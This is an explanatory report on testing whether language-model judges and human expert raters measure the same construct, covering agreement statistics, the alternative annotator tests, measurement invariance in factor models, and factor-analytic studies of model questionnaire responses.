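# Testing whether language models and human experts measure the same construct when their ratings agree

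## What would it mean for a model and an expert to measure the same thing?

Language models now do much of the rating work that trained people once did, such as grading student essays, scoring the answers of other language models, and flagging comments as hateful or unsafe. A model in this role is called a *model judge*, or just a judge. Researchers usually justify trusting a judge by having it rate a sample that human experts have also rated, and showing that its ratings match the experts' about as well as two experts' ratings match each other. The judge may agree with the experts because it assesses the same property they do, or because it follows a different property that tends to accompany that one.

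### Ratings and how closely they match

A rating study has responses (the essays, comments or answers being rated), criteria (the lines of the rubric, such as organisation or use of evidence) and raters. Each rater scores every response on every criterion, so a study with 300 essays, four criteria, three experts and one language model yields 4,800 ratings.

A *construct* is the property that a rating should capture, such as essay quality or hatefulness. A *proxy* is a different property that correlates with the construct in the material being rated. For example, if the better essays in a collection also tend to be longer, length is a proxy for quality in that collection, but it may not be in another. Nobody observes the construct directly, but statisticians can infer a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that would explain why essays with high marks for organisation also tend to get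 high marks for evidence. This inference doesn't establish whether the quantity is the construct or a proxy.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a rater's scores that does not come from random error. If two experts are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between their ratings equals their reliability. *Validity* concerns whether the scores capture the construct, and reliability does not guarantee it. A judge that gives an essay the same score on every run may be scoring its length. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that without valid measures, "even replicable results are uninformative".

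Several statistics measure how closely two sets of ratings match. The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the pairs of ratings lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks. For labels such as "hateful" and "not hateful", researchers mostly use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. Two raters who each label 90% of comments "not hateful" will match on 82% of them even if they label at random. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance, so a match rate of 91% in this case gives a kappa of only 0.5. Quadratic weighted kappa, common in essay scoring, counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. It equals 1 minus the mean squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same response, divided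 by the mean squared difference when their scores are paired at random.

These statistics can differ widely for the same judge. Suppose a judge scores every essay one point below the expert, and the scores have a standard deviation of one point. The Pearson correlation is 1, quadratic weighted kappa is 0.67, and plain kappa is below zero because the two scores never match.

### Same order, same scale, same cause

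The claim that a model judge and an expert measure the same construct may mean only that they rank responses in the same order. Agreement on order is enough for someone who wants to pick the better of two summaries, and a rank correlation is direct evidence of it.

Sameness of scale is a stronger claim. It means that both raters give, on average, the same score to a response of a given quality, so a 4 from the judge indicates the same quality as a 4 from the expert. A school with a pass mark needs this, because a judge that always scores one point low will fail pupils whom the expert would pass, even though it ranks them in the same order.

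Measuring the same thing can also mean that the same property causes both the experts' ratings and the judge's to vary. Ratings can match in order and scale without this being true. A judge that in effect counts words might rank a set of essays much as experts do, and an engineer could rescale its counts to match the experts' marks, even though the essays' quality played no part in the judge's ratings. Conversely, a judge that responds only to quality can still be harsher than the experts, or so noisy that it ranks the essays differently.

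The cause of a model's ratings matters most when the model rates material other than what people checked it on, or when writers start writing to get high ratings from it. Agreement on one set of essays shows only that the model and the experts agree on those essays. Expecting them to agree elsewhere depends on a belief about what produces the ratings.

### Two views of validity

Psychologists faced this problem with personality and intelligence tests, and the founding text is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). It includes a hypothetical test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might instead measure academic ambition, in which case a financial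 threat should produce a different pattern. Deciding between these explanations requires other kinds of evidence. In the example, the test also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with how much performance drops under electric shock, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition a poor explanation.

For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from the network of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs, which they called the nomological network. Two quite different procedures measure the same thing if this network ties them to the same construct. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of both the sun and a gas in a room because theory connects the two, even though no single procedure measures both.

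This is a problem for anyone who treats experts as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated a patient as "rigid" because the patient had straightened a desk blotter, and they see no reason to rank that rating above a pencil-and-paper test. If the psychiatrist and four tests all correlate, the proper conclusion is that all five assess some common factor. The thermometer was first accepted because it agreed with people's sense of hot and cold, but it later replaced that sense as the standard. So a model judge that departs from the experts could in principle be the better instrument. But the case for the thermometer rested on stable melting points, regular relations with gas pressure and eventually the kinetic theory of heat, and closer agreement with people's sense of hot and cold would not have been enough.

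Samuel Messick later developed this line of thought into what became the dominant position in educational testing, that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of scores rather than to the test itself. On this view, validating a judge means assessing how well the evidence supports interpreting its scores as measures of essay quality for a stated purpose.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected this in favor of a much simpler definition: a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On their account, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant, and validation research should study how the attribute affects the score. Michael Kane, who defends the interpretive view, has objected that talk of truth seems hollow in many testing situations. His objection has some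 force for a construct such as hatefulness, where it is far from obvious that there is a single attribute that could cause the scores.

The causal definition needs care when a proxy is involved. Suppose skilled writers write both better and longer essays. Skill then causes both quality and length, so the scores of a judge that responds to length will rise and fall with quality even though quality does not affect them. That judge is not a valid measure of essay quality, but by the letter of the definition it looks like a valid measure of the *writer's skill*, since skill affects length and length affects the score. This is a good reason to take seriously Borsboom and colleagues' demand that researchers examine the process linking an attribute to the scores, as well as the attribute and the scores themselves.

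Their definition states more precisely what a causal claim means, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to believe one. For that, the older idea of a network of varied evidence still seems more useful.

### A judge that beats the second expert

A small calculation shows how far agreement and cause can come apart. Let each expert have a reliability of 0.60, so that two experts correlate at 0.60. Let the judge have a reliability of 0.95 and measure only a proxy, which correlates 0.85 with the construct. If all random errors are independent, the expected correlation between judge and expert is

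r(judge, expert) = r(proxy, construct) × √(reliability of judge × reliability of expert)

which gives 0.85 × √(0.95 × 0.60), or about 0.64. The judge agrees with an expert better than a second expert does. Now move to material where proxy and construct correlate at only 0.20, perhaps because every essay has the same word limit. The same formula gives about 0.15.

| Correlation between | Original material | New material |
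|---|---|---|
| Expert and second expert | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judge and expert | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Expert and construct | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Judge and construct | 0.83 | 0.19 |

The judge outperforms the second expert on the original material because it is more consistent. Random error greatly lowers the experts' correlations but barely affects the judge's, which more than makes up for the judge measuring the wrong construct. Any proxy that correlates above roughly 0.79 with the construct would outperform the second expert.

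The last row of the table shows that, in the original material, the judge's score is a better guide to the construct than a single expert's rating, so a user who works only with that material loses nothing by relying on the score. On the interpretive view, the score's collapse in the new material is a failed prediction that counts against interpreting the scores as measures of quality. On the causal view, the judge never measured quality, even when it outperformed a single expert.

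The original ratings contain a hint of the problem. A judge with reliability 0.95 that measured the construct itself would correlate with an expert at about 0.75, and this one correlates at 0.64. Detecting that shortfall requires good estimates of both reliabilities, which an agreement figure alone does not provide. Even then, the shortfall would not reveal its cause, since a judge that tracks quality plus some stable quirk of its own could produce the same correlation. The calculation also assumes that the experts all measure the same construct, and their disagreements sometimes cast doubt on that.

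The numbers in this example are invented, but there is some reason to suspect that real judges resemble the one it describes. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models, all now old, with human ratings from 20 datasets. GPT-4o, the best overall, averaged a kappa of 0.28 on categorical labels and a Spearman correlation of 0.50 on graded ratings. On the graded ratings, every model correlated more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that one reason is that non-experts rely on surface features that models also pick up well. They also warn that people and models may appear aligned only because similar biases affect both. In this report's terms, such a bias would be a *shared proxy*, a proxy that influences the experts' ratings as well as the judge's.

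### What the replacement tests establish

Until recently, no accepted rule determined how much agreement was enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three human raters and some 50 to 100 responses. It sets aside one rater at a time and records, for each response, whether the model's rating or that person's is closer to the remaining raters' ratings. The model beats that person if its share of wins is significantly larger than the person's share minus a margin, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The recommended margin is 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests.

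Calderon and colleagues also proved that the best possible judge under their measure is one that always returns the human majority vote for labels and the human mean for numerical ratings, regardless of how it arrives at them.

The judge from the example would pass. If there are three experts, ratings are normally distributed, and the judge's scores have the same mean and spread as the experts', then the judge is closer to two of the experts than the third expert is on about 53% of responses. With the margin for experts, anything above 40% is enough if the sample is large enough. Calderon and colleagues tried six real models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed under some prompting method. Models that passed on one criterion did not always pass on another. On images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

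The test requires the same people to rate many of the same responses, which large annotation projects seldom arrange. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes that requirement. The AltRA-Test draws a panel of human ratings, usually three, for each response, replaces one at random with the judge's rating, and measures how much agreement within the panels changes. Repeating this on thousands of resampled responses shows how much of the change could be due to chance. The judge passes if agreement falls by no more than a set margin, by default a tenth of the disagreement among the humans.

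Omar and colleagues derive a formula for that change. When judge and humans use the labels equally often, agreement rises whenever the judge disagrees with the humans less than they disagree with each other. With squared differences as the measure of disagreement, the example's judge raises the agreement of a three-person panel from 0.60 to about 0.63, and the margin would have allowed a drop to 0.56. With enough responses, a judge of this kind would pass with any proxy whose correlation with the construct is above about 0.72. On the new material, the example's judge would lower agreement to 0.30 and fail badly, but no one would find this out without collecting new expert ratings there.

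The test can still serve its own purpose. Omar and colleagues ran 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings under the default prompt, or 95 with each judge's best prompt. The judge raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. One image dataset had independent correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human raters passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is decent evidence that a pass tracks accuracy in the material tested.

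Omar and colleagues state that the test cannot detect errors that the humans and the judge share. In a simulation, they gave each response one tempting wrong label. When both the humans and the judge leaned towards that label, judges less noisy than the humans passed almost every time. When only the humans leaned towards it, the pass rate of such judges fell to 91%, because a judge that avoided the humans' mistake agreed with them less.

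## How does a measurement invariance test work when the groups are raters?

The replacement tests compare one rating per response. A rubric with several criteria also lets researchers compare the correlations among the criteria, which may differ between experts and a judge even if their totals agree well. Psychologists have a standard method for comparing such patterns, developed to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different groups, such as men and women or people in two countries. It tests for *measurement invariance*, the condition that scores relate to the latent variable in the same way in each group.

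Measurement invariance holds when P(X | ξ, G) = P(X | ξ), where X is the scores, ξ the latent variable and G the group. Once ξ is known, knowing the group doesn't help predict the scores. When the groups are raters, invariance means that an essay of a given quality has the same chance of getting a 4 for organisation from the language model as from a human expert.

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, proved that if invariance holds across some characteristic, such as sex, it also holds in any subpopulation that a researcher selects by that characteristic. Agreement lacks this property, since the correlation between two raters falls when all the essays are of similar quality. But Meredith's result covers only the characteristics included in the analysis. He warns that a test can be invariant between men and women but not once the researcher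 also divides them by age. Similarly, a judge might match the experts on a mixed set of essays but not on those by second-language writers.

### The four levels

Researchers usually test for invariance with a factor model, which has one equation for each criterion:

rating = intercept + loading × latent variable + residual

Let the latent variable have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the criterion "use of evidence" has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.6, the expected score on it is 3 for an essay of average quality and 3.6 for an essay one standard deviation better. The residual contains random error and anything specific to the criterion, such as unusually good sources in an otherwise ordinary essay. Each successive level of invariance requires more of these quantities to be equal for both kinds of rater.

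| Level | What must be equal for experts and judge | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which criteria load on each | The broad structure of the ratings, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How the factor relates to outside variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |
| Strict | The residual variances as well | Average scores on short rating scales, and pass rates for responses of equal quality |

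Configural invariance fails if, for example, the experts' marks form one cluster for content and another for language, while the judge's marks all move together. The experts' total score then summarises two qualities, while the judge's summarises only one. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found that published psychology studies seldom test for invariance and often violate it. In nearly half of the comparisons that failed at the configural level, the groups differed in the number of factors, as in this example.

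Metric invariance fails if a criterion is more closely tied to the latent variable for one kind of rater. Suppose a one-unit improvement in quality raises the judge's mark for grammar by 0.9 points but an expert's by only 0.4. A good mark for grammar is then a much stronger sign of a good essay when it comes from the judge. If these slopes, called loadings, are equal, researchers can compare the latent variable's correlations with other variables across groups, as *The Quest for Comparability* explains for a measure of teachers' confidence in several countries. For essays, the other variable might be the writers' later grades.

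Scalar invariance fails if the judge scores essays half a point lower than the experts do for use of evidence when the essays are of the same quality. But if the judge's marks are lower on every criterion in proportion to the loadings, a standard test finds no failure, because the model can attribute the whole gap to a lower mean on the judge's factor. In a study of two countries, that lower mean would be interpreted as a difference between the countries. When the judge and the experts rate the same essays, however, average essay quality is the same for both, so the gap can only come from the raters. The analyst should therefore fix the two factor means to be equal, so that the judge's harshness appears as a difference in intercepts.

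Strict invariance also requires equal residual variances. Meredith argued that fairness requires it, because otherwise people with the same qualifications have different chances of selection. If an essay deserves a 3.5 and the pass mark is 3, a rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 fails it about 2% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 fails it about 16%. The noisier rater is also more likely to pass an essay that deserves a 2.5.

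Scalar invariance ensures that essays of equal quality have equal expected totals. People who use the scores need the reverse, that equal totals indicate equal quality. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that this requires two more conditions. The groups must have the same mean on the latent variable and the same omega, which is the share of the variance in total scores that the latent variable accounts for. When both kinds of rater have rated the same essays, only omega can cause trouble, and the difference in expected quality between equal totals is

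(ω of judge − ω of expert) × C

where C is the distance of the total from the average, expressed in standard deviations of the latent variable. With an omega of 0.95 for the judge and 0.81 for an expert, a total at C = 2 indicates an essay 1.90 standard deviations above average if it came from the judge, but only 1.62 if it came from the expert.

### Short rating scales

Raters usually choose a whole number from 1 to 5, or yes or no. The factor model for such ratings assumes an unobserved continuous response behind each one, and thresholds that divide it into categories. A rater gives a 4 when this response lies between the third and fourth thresholds. At the scalar level, thresholds replace the intercepts.

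Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter*, show that scalar invariance justifies fewer comparisons for categorical ratings than for continuous scores. With three or more categories, it allows researchers to compare factor means, but comparing raw averages requires strict invariance. For yes/no criteria, even comparing factor means requires strict invariance. In their simulations, two groups had equal factor means but different residual variances on some items, and a test of the raw averages reported a difference up to 19.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

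Model judges may well run into this problem, since they are often more consistent than people. One of the five-point items that Tse and colleagues simulated, where most ratings are high, has a loading of 0.6 and a residual variance of 0.64, which gives an average rating of 3.95. A judge with the same loading and thresholds but a residual variance of only 0.16 would have an average rating of 4.11. It would look more lenient than the experts only because its ratings are less noisy. Ratings on this item have more room to err downwards than upwards, so less noise means fewer low ratings.

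### Deciding whether a level holds

An analyst fits the configural model, adds the equalities one level at a time, and checks how much the fit to the observed means and covariances worsens at each step. A chi-square test can make this comparison, but in a large sample it will reject invariance over differences too small to matter, so most researchers look at changes in fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far the model improves on one in which no criteria correlate, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom. The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the average gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts.

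The usual cut-offs come from Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007). Analysts accept a level of invariance if CFI falls by no more than 0.010 and RMSEA rises by no more than 0.015. SRMR may rise by up to 0.030 when they equate loadings and 0.010 when they equate intercepts. *Measurement invariance of the satisfaction with leisure satisfaction scale* gives these limits for samples of more than 300. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* also applies them but notes that there is no consensus on which indices or cut-offs are best.

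The cutoff chosen for the drop in CFI can decide the result. In *Analysing, Interpreting, and Testing the Invariance of the Actor-Partner Interdependence Model*, Gareau, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2016) tested whether two short questionnaires, on sensitivity to one's partner and satisfaction with the relationship, worked in the same way for the men and women in 123 couples. Constraining the loadings to be equal for men and women lowered CFI by 0.005, from 0.987 to 0.982. That drop is acceptable under the usual rule, but exceeds the limit of 0.002 that they took from later simulations. They traced the problem to one satisfaction item, which had a loading of 0.49 for men and 0.75 for women.

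Their remedy was *partial invariance*: they let that item's loading differ and kept the others equal. For a rubric, this would mean that the judge and the experts share a scale on most criteria and that the analyst estimates the exceptions separately. It works best when there are many criteria and few exceptions. Suppose that all loadings are equal and that the judge's marks are half a point lower than the experts' on two of four criteria and the same on the other two. If the factor means are free to differ, the analyst cannot tell whether the judge is harsh on two criteria or harsh overall and lenient on the other two. Fixing the factor means to be equal rules out the second description, but this is justified only because both sides rated the same essays.

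An analyst should also report the differences in rating points, because a fall of 0.012 in CFI could come from a trivial difference in a very precise study or from a difference large enough to change many pupils' grades.

### When both sides rate the same essays

Psychologists designed these tests for studies in which each person belongs to only one group, such as men or women, so there is no way to correlate one group's answers with the other's. In a rating study, however, both the experts and the judge mark the same essay. Treating their ratings as two independent groups gives the wrong standard errors, because the ratings are related. It also discards every covariance between an expert's marks and the judge's.

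Gareau and colleagues had paired data of this kind, and they recommend putting everything into a single model. For a rubric, that model has an expert factor and a judge factor:

expert's rating on criterion j = τ(j, expert) + λ(j, expert) × expert factor + residual

judge's rating on criterion j = τ(j, judge) + λ(j, judge) × judge factor + residual

Here τ is the intercept and λ the loading. The analyst tests for invariance as before, by constraining the loadings, then the intercepts and then the residual variances to be equal across the two raters. The model also includes a correlation between the two factors and, for each criterion, a correlation between the two residuals. The residuals may be correlated because an essay can have much better grammar than its overall quality would suggest, and both raters will then give it a higher mark for grammar than their factors predict. These additions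 make the model larger, so it needs more data and is more likely to fit badly or fail to converge.

An example shows why the correlation between the factors matters. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for argument, 0.7 for organisation, 0.6 for grammar and 0.75 for evidence, for both an expert and the judge. Every rating has a variance of 1, the means are equal, and the two factors correlate at 0.85. When the same rater rates two different criteria, the covariance of the ratings is the product of their loadings. When one rating comes from the expert and the other from the judge, the covariance is that product multiplied by 0.85.

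| Pair of criteria | Both rated by expert | Both rated by judge | One rated by each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument, organisation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Argument, grammar | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Argument, evidence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Organisation, grammar | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Organisation, evidence | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Grammar, evidence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

An independent-groups test uses only the columns for a single rater, which are identical. Apart from sampling error, the ratings therefore pass at every level up to strict invariance, and they would still pass if the factors correlated at 0.2 or not at all. Meredith's definition concerns scores at a given value of one latent variable, and the independent-groups test assumes that both groups have the same one.

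If the expert and the judge shared a single factor, the entries in the last column would equal those in the other columns, but here they are all 15% smaller. With 300 essays, the estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.035, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.78 to 0.92 and exclude 1.

Leaving correlated residuals out of the model can inflate the estimated correlation between the factors, because the factors then have to account for the extra similarity between the raters. Suppose the two raters' residuals correlate at 0.3 on every criterion. A simple least-squares fit that omits these correlations but uses the correct loadings would put the correlation between the factors at about 0.92 instead of 0.85.

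Total scores alone would not show whether the expert and the judge have the same factor. Without correlated residuals, their totals in this example correlate at 0.69, whereas they would correlate at 0.81 if the factors were the same. But a correlation of 0.69 could also come from a judge that has exactly the expert's factor and much more noise, with an omega of 0.58 instead of 0.81. The paired model can tell these cases apart because it estimates the noise from how strongly each rater's marks on different criteria correlate.

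A drawback is that a general liking for an essay can raise one expert's marks on all four criteria, and the model will include this in the expert's factor. Two experts' factors may then correlate at well below 1, so a judge whose factor correlates at 0.85 with each expert's could be as close to the experts as they are to each other. It therefore makes sense to give each expert a separate factor and compare the judge's correlations with those among the experts. Even a correlation of 1 would not show whether the common factor is the construct or a proxy that both sides share.

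Psychologists already use this design when different people describe the same person. In *Measuring irritability across childhood, adolescence, and young adulthood*, parents and children both rated the children's irritability. The model had two correlated factors, one for each kind of rater, and its fit did not worsen when the loadings, thresholds and residual variances were set equal across raters. This is full invariance in the usual sense, but it does not constrain how closely the two factors correlate.

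### Good statistics from meaningless items

A factor model can also fit well when there is no sensible construct behind the ratings. Maul (2017), in *Rethinking Traditional Methods of Survey Validation*, started with a questionnaire on whether people can change their intelligence and replaced the key word with the meaningless word "gavagai". He then tried items made of filler text, and finally items with no text. The answers still produced respectable reliability and an acceptable fit to a one-factor model. Maul concluded that researchers should regard such results as a "default expectation" for survey data, not as evidence of validity.

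Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, think this goes too far. In their experience, researchers have to work hard to find items that fit a single factor, and many published scales need several factors, which would be hard to explain if good fit were the default. Arias and colleagues (2020), in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, agree with many of Maul's criticisms but doubt that his results discredit factor analysis.

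Maul's experiments still seem to be a serious reason for caution about using factor models with raters. Someone who has already decided that an essay is good can easily give it a high mark on a meaningless criterion such as "gavagai", and there is no obvious reason why a language model couldn't do the same. Marks on that criterion would then correlate with marks on the other criteria among both humans and models, so a good fit within each group is weak evidence that the rubric's criteria mean anything.

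The correlation between the factors is harder to produce by accident. A habit of giving every essay high marks can't create it, because that habit doesn't make one essay's marks differ from another's. Both groups of raters must be responding to something that varies between essays, but that could still be a vague overall impression, so a high correlation doesn't make up for rubric criteria that have no clear meaning.

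### Is invariance necessary?

Researchers disagree about what follows when a test fails. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007) call strict invariance a necessary condition for comparing constructs across groups. Others think this requirement rules out good comparisons. Most of the debate has been about surveys that compare countries.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, argue that much non-invariance is an arithmetic result of bounded survey scales. A group whose answers cluster near one end of the scale has less room to vary, so its correlations shrink even if its members understand the questions the same way as everyone else. The same could happen with a lenient judge. Suppose the continuous responses behind two pass/fail criteria correlate at 0.56. If half of the essays pass each criterion, the pass/fail marks correlate at 0.38. If 90% pass each, the correlation falls to 0.29,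 and an analyst who treats the marks as continuous will find lower loadings.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with this. They are right about the pass/fail example, because a model with thresholds recovers the 0.56 in both cases. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintain that the standard version of the test, as most researchers use it, does produce such artefacts. The model with thresholds is therefore the better choice for raters whenever marks cluster at one end of the scale.

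Welzel and colleagues also propose treating a measure as comparable if it has the expected connections with other variables, whether or not it passes an invariance test. This is close to Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a network. Meuleman and colleagues object that comparing these connections across groups already assumes that the measure is comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, add that a measure can have all the expected correlations and still be biased. Their point applies to model judges. For example, if better students write longer essays, a judge that scores length will predict the students' later grades quite well.

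Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue more generally against requiring invariance. They point out that invariance means there are no interactions between items and groups, and that averages are still well defined when there are interactions. A medical trial can report the average effect of a drug that works better in some patients than in others. By the same reasoning, if a school has decided to use the total of four marks, it can compare the judge's average total with the experts', even if the judge is harsher on evidence and more lenient on grammar. Leaving out those two criteria would change what the school set out to measure. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still regard invariance tests as useful for finding problems.

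This is convincing for averages, but whether it helps in a given case depends on how people use the scores. In *The Mismeasure of Culture*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) consider invariance testing inappropriate for most comparisons between cultures. They make an exception for selecting individuals, the use psychometricians originally had in mind. Grading is such a case. A pupil who is good at using evidence but weak in grammar loses marks under the judge in the example above, and another pupil's equal gain does not make up for that. Someone who only wants to know whether one chatbot's answers are better on average than another's has less to worry about, as long as the judge's differences from the experts affect both chatbots' answers equally.

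The dispute is about whether researchers may compare scores after a failed test, which is a slightly different question from whether a judge and an expert measure the same thing. For the question about the construct, a failure on one criterion is itself useful information. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats non-invariance this way, as an effect whose causes researchers should try to find. If the judge gives equally good essays lower marks for evidence than experts do, the next step is to find out which essays account for the gap and what they have in common.

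## What have factor-analytic comparisons of people and language models found?

Researchers have run factor analyses on language models for several years, but seldom on the ratings that models give. Most studies have used personality questionnaires, workplace surveys or ability tests. Their results don't carry over directly to models used as judges, because a factor analysis describes how the rows of data differ. When people fill in a questionnaire, each row is a person. With language models, a row may be a model, a character that a model plays, or an essay that it rates.

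| What the model does | What each row is | What a factor describes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a questionnaire as itself | A model | Differences between models |
| Answers as an assigned character | A character | Differences that one model portrays between characters |
| Takes an ability test | A model | Differences in performance between models |
| Rates essays or answers | An essay or answer | Differences between essays, according to the judge |

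### Personality questionnaires

In human samples, the 60 items of the Big Five Inventory-2 fall fairly cleanly into five groups, one for each trait it measures, such as extraversion. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave the questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models' default answers hardly varied between runs, even at a higher randomness setting, which made them useless for factor analysis. The researchers therefore had each model answer as 100 *personas*, fictional people described in a few short statements about their jobs and habits.

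The five groups of items did not appear in any language model's answers. A five-factor model of those answers had a comparative fit index (CFI) between 0.24 and 0.58, far below the 0.95 that Sühr and colleagues took as acceptable. Because the comparison failed at the configural level, they did not test whether the loadings were equal.

Some of that misfit is unrelated to language models, because a five-factor model also fitted people badly (a CFI of 0.71 on a similar questionnaire), and 100 completed questionnaires is a small sample for 60 items. A fairer comparison uses a more detailed factor model, which divides each trait into three narrower ones and adds a factor for the general tendency to agree with statements. This model fits people's answers acceptably or nearly so, but its estimation did not converge for any of the language models.

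The models' tendency to agree was unusually strong. Sühr and colleagues gave them a second questionnaire, which about a million people had also answered, and compared agreement with statements that describe a trait and statements that describe its opposite. A person who agrees with "I am extraverted" will usually disagree with "I am introverted", so the average person's bias towards agreeing is close to zero. On the five-point scale, the bias was 0.6 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of people, and 1.5 for the other two models.

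The usual reliability statistics did not reveal these problems. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items of a scale vary together, averaged 0.94 for Llama 2 in one setting and 0.87 for people. In the same setting, a model with one factor per trait had an average CFI of only 0.49. Alpha is hard to interpret as reliability when the factor model behind it fits this badly.

These three models are now old. *Position* (2025) points out that a failure of invariance could mean either that the questionnaire is flawed or that personality works differently in language models, if they have one at all. More recent studies have examined what distinguishes one model's answers from another's.

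Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time and without personas. They scored each model on the strongest factor of each questionnaire, then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores per model. The first component, the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 47.1% of it, and the second accounted for 12.0%. If the scores had been unrelated, the first component would have accounted for only about 8% by chance in a sample of 50 models.

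The component correlates with scores on questionnaires about subjects that psychologists treat as separate. The correlation exceeded 0.5 in absolute value for 32 of the 45 questionnaires, including ones on empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure. Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily experiences.

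This reading rests on two main pieces of evidence. First, when the models were asked to answer as a typical human, they disagreed with each other less on some items than before, and a score built from those items correlated at 0.86 with the component. Second, three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. In a regression on the 289 items with usable data, items about inner life were more positively related to the component (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), and socially desirable items more negatively (−0.41).

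Social desirability was the stronger predictor, and all six properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. The Pinocchio label therefore probably describes only part of the component. Using only the strongest factor of each questionnaire also makes a general component easier to find, and the study had no human sample, so it did not test invariance. The results are still a good reason not to treat a model's score on an empathy questionnaire as a measure of empathy, since the score may mostly reflect a way of answering that also affects many other questionnaires.

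### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers hope to replace survey participants with language models that imitate them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this in *Plausible but Not Valid*, using data from 263 Lithuanian employees. The employees had answered four questionnaires, on work performance, work engagement, attitudes to change and engagement with change, with three subscales each and 68 items in total. The researchers gave profiles of 100 of these employees to 37 models, several of them released in 2026. Each profile contained 11 facts, such as age, role and sector, and the model had to answer all 68 items as that person in a single reply.

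The study checked whether the subscales stayed distinct using the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which divides the average correlation between items from two different subscales by the typical correlation between items from the same subscale. A ratio near 1 means the items are as closely related to the other subscale as to their own, and researchers often treat a ratio above 0.85 as too high. The employees' answers exceeded this limit for 4 of 12 pairs of subscales, or 33%. The models' answers exceeded it for 67% of pairs on average. Qwen 3.5 397B matched the employees' 33%, but two models exceeded the limit for 11 of the 12 pairs. On all four questionnaires, a single general factor also accounted for more of the shared variance in the models' answers than in the employees'.

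Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the loadings themselves, with a statistic called Tucker's congruence coefficient. If an item's loading is a in the human data and b in the model's data, the coefficient for a factor is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

where the sums run over the items. It equals 1 when the two sets of loadings are proportional. The trouble is that φ can be high even when the loadings have nothing to do with each other. Suppose both sets have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If someone matched the items at random, the expected φ would be 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²), or 0.90, simply because all the loadings are fairly large and positive. Analysts also pair up the factors in whichever way agrees best, which raises φ further.

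The researchers corrected for this by shuffling the item labels in each model's loadings 500 times and recalculating φ each time. A model counted as better than chance if fewer than 25 of the 500 shuffled values were at least as high as its real φ.

| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ after shuffling | Models better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
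| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Work engagement has the highest mean φ, but work performance has the clearest evidence of a preserved structure. The first row excludes seven models because their factor analysis produced no valid solution, while the last two rows each count two such models as failures. A model may also fail because the questionnaire's loadings are so similar that shuffling them makes little difference, so a failure doesn't prove that the model's structure is wrong.

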